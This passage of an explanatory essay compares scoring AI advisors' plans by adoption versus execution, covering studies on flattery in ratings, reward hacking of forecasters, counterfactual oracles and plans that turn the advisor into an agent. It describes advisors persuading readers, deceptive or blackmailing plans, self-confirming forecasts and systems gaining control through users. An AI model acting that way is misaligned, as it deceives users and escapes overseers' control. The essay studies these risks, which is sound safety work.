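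MONA prevents only tricks that need several steps, so it doesn't prevent a misleading memo, which needs one. The agent still gains if it can make the overseer think well of a bad plan, as happened in the experiments on approval training. *MONA* notes that this is more likely if the agent can argue for its action before the overseer judges it.

The method also discourages good plans that the overseer can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have given the move little approval. In January 2025, *MONA* described the method as intended for much more capable systems and probably unnecessary for those of the time.

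### Rating advice after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, are more worried about errors in foresight. Someone who rates a chatbot straight after a conversation is partly rating their own expectations, and the chatbot can raise those by exaggerating. The researchers' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating:

1. The chatbot advises a simulated customer who can't see the products' details.
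2. The customer buys one of three products or buys nothing.
3. A language model simulates what the customer discovers afterwards, such as whether a television has the 8K resolution they needed.
4. The customer compares two such experiences, and the chatbot learns from the preference.

The researchers measured the real value of each decision separately. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable product is worth −1. A suitable purchase is worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying twice the lowest price is worth 0.5.

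They then had 200 people use chatbots trained with immediate or delayed ratings.

| Result for the people advised | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally pleased with both chatbots at first, but those who used the one trained on immediate ratings ended up worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

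This method trains a version of S_rec, with the customer as the executor and the customer's satisfaction in place of U. The customer can refuse, so the chatbot still gains by persuading them to buy a suitable product. The method can exclude side effects of the message, because the model can simulate the outcome from the purchase without using the conversation. The simple formula for S_rec therefore fits better than usual.

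A chatbot that talks a customer out of a good purchase may still never get a lower rating for it. In the study with 200 people, those who bought nothing learned nothing further about the products, and the same would happen in training if it works the same way. A designer who wanted to train S_exec could make the simulated customer follow every recommendation, including a recommendation to buy nothing.

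*MONA* replies to Liang and colleagues that judging by results can reward tricks spread over several steps. It recommends relying on foresight and dealing with flattery by other means. The experiments support both positions because their measures of results differed in quality. Judging by results made the advice more honest in the shopping task, where the measure matched what customers wanted, but encouraged discrimination by nationality in the loan task, where the measure rewarded it. A hospital that trusts its infection figures therefore has more reason to use hindsight than one whose staff can easily leave cases out of the count.

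### Training on executed research ideas

Computers can carry out many research ideas about language models from start to finish, so a system can be trained on the results of real execution. Paying people to carry out the ideas would be too expensive for this. In the earlier study where 43 researchers each carried out an idea, Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. At an average of 103 hours, each idea cost about $2,660, not including computing.

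Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, replaced the researchers with an automatic executor. One language model proposes an idea in words, a coding model turns it into changes to an existing program, and a cluster of computers runs the program and returns the result. The two tasks were to speed up the training of a small language model and to improve a model's accuracy at mathematics. An idea that failed to run scored 0.

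This method trains the idea generator on S_exec, with the coding model as the executor. The coding model attempts every idea it receives, so making an idea attractive does not raise its score. On the mathematics task, the average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, but the best score in each round did not rise. On the other task, the generator increasingly repeated two simple changes, which accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end.

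The zero for failed runs helps explain this. Suppose an ambitious idea would reach 60% accuracy, but the coding model gets it to run only 40% of the time. Its average score is 24%. A simple idea that reaches 48% and runs 95% of the time scores 45.6%, so training favours the simple idea. That ranking is correct for this coding model, but a better coding model might reverse it. Ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet for the mathematics task ran successfully 84% of the time when the same model wrote the code and 42% when GPT-5 wrote it.

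Si and colleagues got better results by leaving the generator unchanged and using the scores to guide a search. In each round, the generator received earlier ideas and their results, then proposed combinations of the successful ones and entirely new ideas. The best idea reached 69.4% accuracy on the mathematics task, compared with 48.0% for the original program and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. Search may suit an advisor that recommends one plan better than training that raises the average, because the advisor needs only one excellent idea.

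Running every proposal becomes too expensive with larger models. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical training run needs scores for 25,600 proposals. At about 45 hours of processor time each, running them all would cost more than $16 million. The paper instead divides the work among three models. A proposer suggests a change to how a language model is trained. A forecaster uses the results of earlier experiments to predict the gain from the change, and the proposer's reward depends mainly on this prediction. A builder writes the code for the few proposals that the researchers run.

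The forecaster estimates S_exec with the builder as the executor, but the proposer learns to exploit the forecaster's mistakes. A forecaster given only the first 100 results initially ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. After 128 training steps, it ranked only 37% correctly, worse than chance. In one case, it overrated a change to the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. The change made results worse, but its share of the training proposals for that family of models rose from 30% to 79%.

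Lin and colleagues corrected the forecaster by periodically running the proposals it rated highest and adding the results to its records. The share of proposals with the harmful change then fell to 8%, and the forecaster still ranked 61% of pairs correctly after 128 steps. When the researchers ran randomly chosen proposals instead, the average gain on the main group of tasks was about a third smaller. On those tasks, the trained proposer did better on average than the much stronger model used as its forecaster, although 39% of its proposals still made the target model worse.

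Using forecasts to choose which plans to test does not cause the selection problem that arises when hospitals choose whether to adopt a plan. The researchers select a proposal because the forecaster rates it highly, then run it and record the result even if it is bad. A health ministry could do the same with the plans its advisor rates highest, provided it assigned them to hospitals at random.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,653 completed experiments to test how well a model can predict the results of a plan before anyone carries it out. They compared the predicted ranking of changes with the actual ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The average correlation was 0.506 without records of earlier experiments and 0.774 with records from the same research setting. These records seem hard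 to replace with more reasoning. In one setting, having the model reason for as long as possible raised the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records raised it to 0.892.

Records from other settings also helped, but they could mislead a simpler method. It predicted that an optimiser change would improve a model because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The change made the model worse because the model already used that optimiser. Wang and colleagues also asked for the median gain, whereas S_exec is an average. For the risky project in the funding example, the median is 0 and the average is 40. A forecaster for an advisor should therefore predict the average or the whole range of outcomes.

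### Separating search, forecast and write-up

The same division of labour could work for an advisor. One component searches for plans, another forecasts what would happen if the executor carried them out, and a third writes up the chosen plan. The designer can then reward each for its own job.

| Component | Reward it for | Do not reward it for |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding plans with high forecast execution scores | Adoption, or praise from readers |
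| Forecast | Accuracy on plans that somebody carried out | Good outcomes, or forecasts that come true because people read them |
| Write-up | Readers' accurate understanding of the plan and forecast | Adoption |

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a reward for the forecasting component. A model reads two research ideas, reasons about them and predicts which will do better. It earns a reward for a correct prediction, whichever idea wins, and for following the required format. When the researchers used reinforcement learning from the start, the model learned to get the reward without completing its reasoning, so they first trained it on examples of complete reasoning.

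The search component is rewarded for favorable forecasts, so it may learn to describe plans in ways that raise the forecast without improving the plan. The designer can reduce this risk by giving the forecaster only a plain list of steps. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write research plans, which an evaluator grades against a list of criteria without anyone carrying them out. For a similar purpose, the instructions forbid the model to praise its own plan or claim to have results already. The grade still measures the quality of a written plan, so it can't replace a forecast of what the plan would achieve.

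The write-up component receives the plan and the forecast and can't change either. To test a memo, the designer could ask readers how many infections the plan would prevent, what it would cost and what might go wrong. The memo passes if their answers match the forecast, whether or not the board adopts the plan. For example, it fails if the forecast is that the plan would prevent 100 infections and readers think it would prevent 150. Readers' understanding is a better target than their approval because the designer can check it against the forecast.

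The three components also have to be kept separate during training. If the designer trained them together on the number of infections prevented after each memo, each would be rewarded for whatever persuaded the board, and the system would learn S_rec again. Lin and colleagues avoid joint training by keeping the weights of the forecaster and the builder fixed, so only the proposer learns from the reward.

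## What can go wrong when plans are scored by their execution?

Scoring a plan by its execution removes the advisor's reward for persuading its reader. It doesn't correct a mistaken measure of value or stop a plan from deceiving somebody else or putting the advisor in charge, but an advisor that uses S_rec has these problems too. The execution score also adds problems because it ignores what happens when someone reads the plan. A terrible plan no longer scores lower because the reader would probably refuse it, and harm caused by reading a plan no longer lowers its score.

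Suppose a lakeside town asks an advisor how to get clearer water at its beach. U is the number of clear days per year, and the fallback, V0, is 100. Reed beds that filter run-off from nearby farms would give 220 clear days, and a chemical that kills everything in the lake would give 350.

### Harmful instructions in plain view

S_exec ranks the chemical first because U leaves out the fish. The obedient-copy proposal has the same weakness, since an advisor instructed to make its user happy would tell the user to take drugs. In both cases the advisor gains nothing by hiding the harm, whereas S_rec would reward a memo that hid it, as with the plan to close the hospital.

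An openly harmful proposal can still be useful. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines asking for ways to prevent human suffering and getting a long list of methods for killing everyone, then a list of methods for lobotomising everyone. The good plans might not appear. But he thinks the list would be worth having, because the designers could see their mistake, correct the system and ask again. The town could add living fish to U, and the chemical would drop down the ranking. An agent with the original U would have dosed the lake before the town could make that correction.

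This safeguard works only if the reader notices the harm and refuses. A reader can easily foresee dead fish, but would have trouble foreseeing that a chemical will reach the town's wells ten years later. Readers may also comply with advice they should question. Most people in Luettgau and colleagues' experiment reported following even high-stakes advice, though a safety system had already screened it.

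### How many bad plans there are to reject

The share of harmful plans matters as much as the reader's judgement. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, who asks us to imagine all the plans that would cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of them involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values. Human values are complicated, so few of the plans that work will happen to respect them. The list itself is dangerous, even if no agent ever acts on it. Wentworth thinks people are far too optimistic if they expect half of the plans to be reasonable when they ask an oracle for 100.

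Let g be the share of high-scoring plans that are acceptable, and m the chance that a reviewer wrongly approves a bad one. Suppose the reviewer reads the plans in random order, always approves an acceptable plan, and stops at the first approval. The chance that the approved plan is bad is

(1 − g) · m / (g + (1 − g) · m).

Suppose a reviewer approves every acceptable plan and misses 2% of the bad ones. If half the plans are acceptable, about 2% of the approved plans will be bad. If only one plan in 1,000 is acceptable, about 95% of the approved plans will be bad. Real reviewers may miss much more than 2%. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading tasks, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers even before the model had learned to mislead them. At that rate, 29% of approved plans would be bad even if half of all plans were acceptable.

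Nobody has measured g, and Wentworth's argument doesn't cover how it varies between tasks. A commenter tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure each time but clearly fails for chess, so something about the task must matter. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how difficult the task is and how closely it is tied to the real world. The first commenter accepted this but still wanted to know why the danger should begin at any particular level of difficulty.

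A designer can reduce the risk of harmful plans by restricting what an advisor can propose. A chess program considers only legal moves, so none of its plans involves acquiring money or power. Similarly, an advisor that could choose only the plants, pipes and positions for a reed bed would have few ways to do serious harm. But it could never suggest paying farmers to use less fertiliser, which might be the best plan.

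### What the summary leaves out

A council will rarely read a complicated plan in full, so it has to judge a summary. The full plan for the lake might be 300 pages of delivery dates and pump settings that never mention fish.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2012 about the last line of Karnofsky's pseudocode, `report($leading_action)`. If the chess computer Deep Blue tells you to move a pawn and you ask why, the complete answer is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. A program that gives a shorter answer needs a rule for choosing one. Yudkowsky sketched a rule by which the program models the user and the world, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match reality, and picks an explanation on that basis. The calculation then includes the user's mind again, which S_exec had removed. The rule may also reward explanations that make their own predictions come true, since that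 also makes the user's beliefs match reality.

Armstrong considers the summary almost the whole problem. In *Tools versus agents*, he wants summaries to be reasonably accurate, free of irrelevant detail and not designed to seduce. He also wants a person outside the universe who saw how the future turned out to agree with the summary. These requirements are hard to turn into a rule that a program can follow. People's later agreement is a poor test, as Armstrong's example of a mass killing described as a cure showed.

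If the designers of a rule that ignores people's reactions forget to include something, such as human autonomy, the plan can destroy it without the summary having to mention it. The designers also can't simply show people a range of summaries and ask which are best, because those people don't know what the plans really involve. Armstrong thinks spot checks would help a little. If one summary in 50 misdescribes its plan, inspectors who compare 20 summaries with the full plans still have a 67% chance of finding nothing wrong.

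The test suggested for the write-up component, which checks whether readers' expectations match a fixed forecast, solves part of the problem. A summary that calls killing people a cure would fail if the test included a question about how many people would be alive. But the test covers only the questions somebody thought to include. Readers could know the number of clear days and the cost without learning that the fish will die. The questions should therefore be written by people who didn't choose U, because those who chose it would probably forget the same things again.

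Readers could also ask for more detail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a system that lets users question any part of an explanation in increasing depth, though it acknowledges that some roughly correct predictions will still be hard to interpret fully. An S_rec advisor needs summaries just as much, and it has an incentive to make them misleading.

### Persuasion as a step in the plan

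S_exec can reward a plan that deceives somebody other than its reader, as with the mayor and the farmer in the bridge example. Suppose a plan has the town write to every farmer, falsely claiming that fertiliser has poisoned a neighbour's well. The farmers stop using fertiliser and the lake has 300 clear days, so this plan beats the reed beds. It can also win under S_rec, where it scores 200 if the council is 50% likely to adopt it, while the reed beds score 196 if the council is 80% likely to adopt them.

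The council can object to the lie because it has to appear in the plan, but a visible step can still have a hidden purpose. A commenter on the Wentworth dialogue imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a chess grandmaster. The oracle's plan is to ask him how his trip to Madrid went and then request another plan. The question reads like small talk, but it works as a blackmail threat because the grandmaster realises that the player knows about his affair, and he tries to lose gracefully.

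A designer could score each message in a plan as if its recipient had received a plain, accurate statement instead. If an honest letter to the farmers would lead to 180 clear days, the letter plan would score 180 and rank below the reed beds. This extends the fixed wording of the memo to everyone the plan contacts. This method doesn't cover actions that frighten people without any false statement, such as sending inspectors in protective suits to take samples from the farmers' ditches.

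No scoring rule prevents manipulation if the user asks for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that people could use even a system without goals to write tailored propaganda or to work out how to suppress political opposition. Manipulation is then the purpose of the plan, so S_exec will rank the most effective manipulation first.

### Plans that put the advisor to work

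In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argues that an advisor is one of its users' resources. The best plan makes good use of their money, energy and influence, and a very capable AI advisor may be more useful than any of these. He concludes that, for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the advisor into an agent with that goal. This plan gets better as the advisor becomes more capable.

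The title is loosely worded, because the argument doesn't require the advisor to want anything, only an accurate S_exec and a list of resources that includes the advisor. Suppose connecting the advisor to the lake's sluice gates would give 330 clear days, 110 more than the reed beds. The plan may not propose this openly. Armstrong suggests that it could be a complicated project that creates an agent as a side effect, or copies the advisor's software into an agent. It could also arrange for people to keep consulting the advisor and following its suggestions. If town workers asked the advisor every hour which gates to open, it would control the lake through them.

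One commenter replied that a limited request should be safe, because an advisor told to produce a million paperclips and stop wouldn't propose an agent that makes paperclips forever. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the advisor's actions but not the content of its plan, which could still turn the advisor into an agent. He also distinguished between stopping an algorithm and making sure that its hardware and software have little further effect on the world.

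He acknowledged that the argument is easiest to show in a toy example with two ready-made designs, a tool and an agent, and that nobody knew how far it applied to real systems. Another commenter expected future tools to develop from earlier ones that had not turned into agents. That is some reassurance, but a route planner's safety record is little evidence about an advisor whose plans can contain anything. The route planner can't propose rewriting itself because its plans contain only roads.

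The designer can remove the advisor from the executor's resources. The model used for scoring would then assume that the advisor is switched off once it delivers the plan, so neither the sluice connection nor the hourly questions would raise the plan's score. The plan might still involve buying another company's AI system, so the rule would have to cover those too. Another drawback is that asking for advice again is often sensible. A chess plan that covered every possible reply would be impossibly long, whereas "play this move, then ask again" is short and works well. A compromise is to let people return for advice, but score each new plan separately and give the earlier plan no credit for their return.

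S_rec has the same problem and adds to it, because it can also reward a memo for making readers more dependent on the advisor.

### Answering about one world to influence another

When an advisor calculates S_exec, it evaluates a world in which people carry out the plan and nobody reads the memo, but its answer still appears in the real world. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes therefore distinguish two properties of an oracle. An oracle is counterfactual if it makes predictions about a world that its prediction doesn't influence, and consequence-blind if it ignores any connection between its prediction and the world when choosing what to predict.

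They compare the difference to asking a person whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress their friends.

| The question is about | The oracle ignores the effects of its answer | The oracle takes the effects into account |
|---|---|---|
| A world its answer can't influence | It forecasts that world | It may distort the forecast to influence the real world |
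| The real world | It may overlook its own influence and forecast less accurately | It may choose the self-confirming forecast that best serves its objective |

Suppose the lake advisor has learned to care about the accuracy of all its future forecasts. A dead lake is much easier to predict than a living one. When the town asks what would happen if it built reed beds, the advisor says 90 clear days instead of 220. That is worse than doing nothing, so the town may choose the chemical, and the advisor's later forecasts would then be almost perfect. Blanking the memo in the scoring model doesn't prevent this, because it specifies only what the advisor should predict, not why it gives the answer it does.

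Training with hidden answers does discourage such distortion. If the town builds the reed beds in a hidden episode, the advisor's forecast is wrong by 130 days, and it receives a squared-error penalty of 130² = 16,900. The advisor answers before the random draw, so it can't be honest only in the episodes that count. But training penalises false forecasts only for plans that people sometimes carry out in hidden episodes. Rubi and Johannes raise a related concern, that training may favour models of a hypothetical world that are easy to predict, because nobody can check what would have happened there.

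They describe two kinds of counterfactual oracle. The first knows that people will read its answers, but its objective concerns only the hypothetical world. The hidden-answer method trains this kind. The second doesn't know that people read its answers. They consider the second kind safer but much harder to build, because developers would have to find and remove that knowledge, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the system couldn't work it out from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

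A system that judged each forecast only by that forecast's accuracy would have no reason to give the false figure of 90. Rubi and Johannes think it's plausible that ordinary training produces such a system, but they don't know of a way to guarantee that it will.

A system built to use S_exec could end up considering the effects of its message, as an S_rec advisor is designed to do, without anyone knowing.

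### When several oracles answer at once

People can still see other oracles' answers when one oracle's answer is hidden. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if everyone saw the other oracle's answer but not its own.

The earlier example of a company that earns 4.2 + 0.6 · o after people read a forecast o shows what follows. If the two oracles forecast x and y, the best answers satisfy

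x = 4.2 + 0.6 · y and y = 4.2 + 0.6 · x.

The only solution is x = y = 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that hiding the answer was meant to avoid. Neither oracle tried to influence anyone, and each correctly predicted the world it was asked about.

A single oracle can run into the same problem if it predicts a world in which it doesn't exist. People there would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle, which would have to predict what people would do without it, and so on. A similar problem can arise if the designer removes the lake advisor from the model, because the imagined town may find a replacement.

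The designer could instead imagine a world where no oracle can exist, but Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train a system to predict such a world. That world might also be too different from ours to be useful. Even deciding what it should exclude is hard, since trading programs and human investors also make forecasts that come true because people believe them.

Their simpler suggestion is to replace the oracles in the model with a system that gives fixed answers. If everyone in the company example reads a fixed forecast of 6, the oracle's best answer is 7.8. This is the only correct forecast, and the oracle has no influence over the fixed one. For plans, a standard order that lists only the steps serves a similar purpose, as long as it replaces every advisor's memo.

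Interacting oracles are probably less of a problem for execution scores than for forecasts of prices. The plan sets the actions directly, so no forecast can affect whether the town builds its reed beds. Other advisors' forecasts can still affect people outside the plan, such as farmers who use more fertiliser after reading that the lake will soon be clean.

### Harm from reading the plan

Because the execution score ignores side effects of the message, it gives no credit for false alarms, but it also overlooks real damage.

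Suppose a water company asks how to protect its pipes, and the advisor lists the ten places where they are easiest to break. Reinforcing those places would prevent 50 breaks a year. If the list becomes public, vandals use it before the work begins and cause 60 extra breaks. S_exec is then 50, while S_rec is 50 · a − 60, where a is the probability that the company does the work. S_rec is negative for any value of a. The execution score also overrates good plans that nobody follows, but recommending one usually wastes only the effort of writing it up.

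A separate check can look for this kind of damage. The check that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues designed for their predictor could block the list of weak pipes without crediting the advisor for any good effects of publishing it, but it would miss harms that nobody had specified.

### Advisors without goals

Some researchers hope to avoid several of these dangers by building an advisor that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and 12 co-authors, proposes such an advisor, called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories that explain its data, and another uses them to calculate the probability of an answer to a question. Bengio and his co-authors argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have no goals and could affect the world only by giving probabilities.

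If training worked perfectly, each question would have one correct probability given the data and the system's starting assumptions. The system would then be consequence-blind, because it could not choose an answer for its effect on readers. The paper acknowledges that real training will only approximate this.

The Scientist AI paper acknowledges that asking for action plans could bring back the risk of instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with many tasks. A user could build an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and automatically carrying out the answers. The paper proposes using another copy of Scientist AI to block answers that are too likely to cause harm. It adds that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

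In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who liked the general approach thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that classifies chess moves by quality is not an agent under the paper's definition. But if somebody plays the move it rates highest, the program becomes a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed. The same applies to an advisor that only calculates S_exec, if people always carry out its top plan.

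A defender of the approach replied that training matters more than labels. The defender argued that a system is more likely to become a dangerous agent if developers reward it for results in the world, especially results that take many actions over a long time, and placed systems rewarded only for accurate answers at the safer end of a range. The critic agreed that there was a range but expected the safeguards to fail for systems much more capable than people. Another participant pointed out that a less agentic method might need more computing power to reach the same ability, which could offset some of the benefit.

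The defender also explained that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about a result even if people try to prevent it. Their outputs therefore change when people's likely responses change. An honest oracle gives the same answer however people will respond, as long as its answer doesn't affect what it is predicting.

This suggests a test that separates the two scores. In the hospital example, an S_rec advisor switches from washbasins to ventilation when the board becomes more receptive, whereas an S_exec advisor recommends ventilation either way. By the defender's standard, the S_exec advisor does not act like an agent towards the board. But its plan still depends on how everyone else will respond. If the farmers would ignore one letter about fertiliser, the search will look for a letter they won't ignore. Carrying out the plan can therefore mean acting like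 an agent towards the farmers, even though the advisor does not act like one towards the town.

The defender considered asking for a plan much less worrying than connecting the system to the world in a continuous loop, while another participant thought it was probably less worrying but was not certain. Asking for plans can come to resemble such a loop, however. If the town asks for a plan once and debates it for a month, people have time to object. But when software requests a new plan every hour, reports the farmers' latest reactions and carries out the reply, the loop as a whole will keep adapting until it gets past the farmers' resistance, even if each plan comes from a system with no goals.
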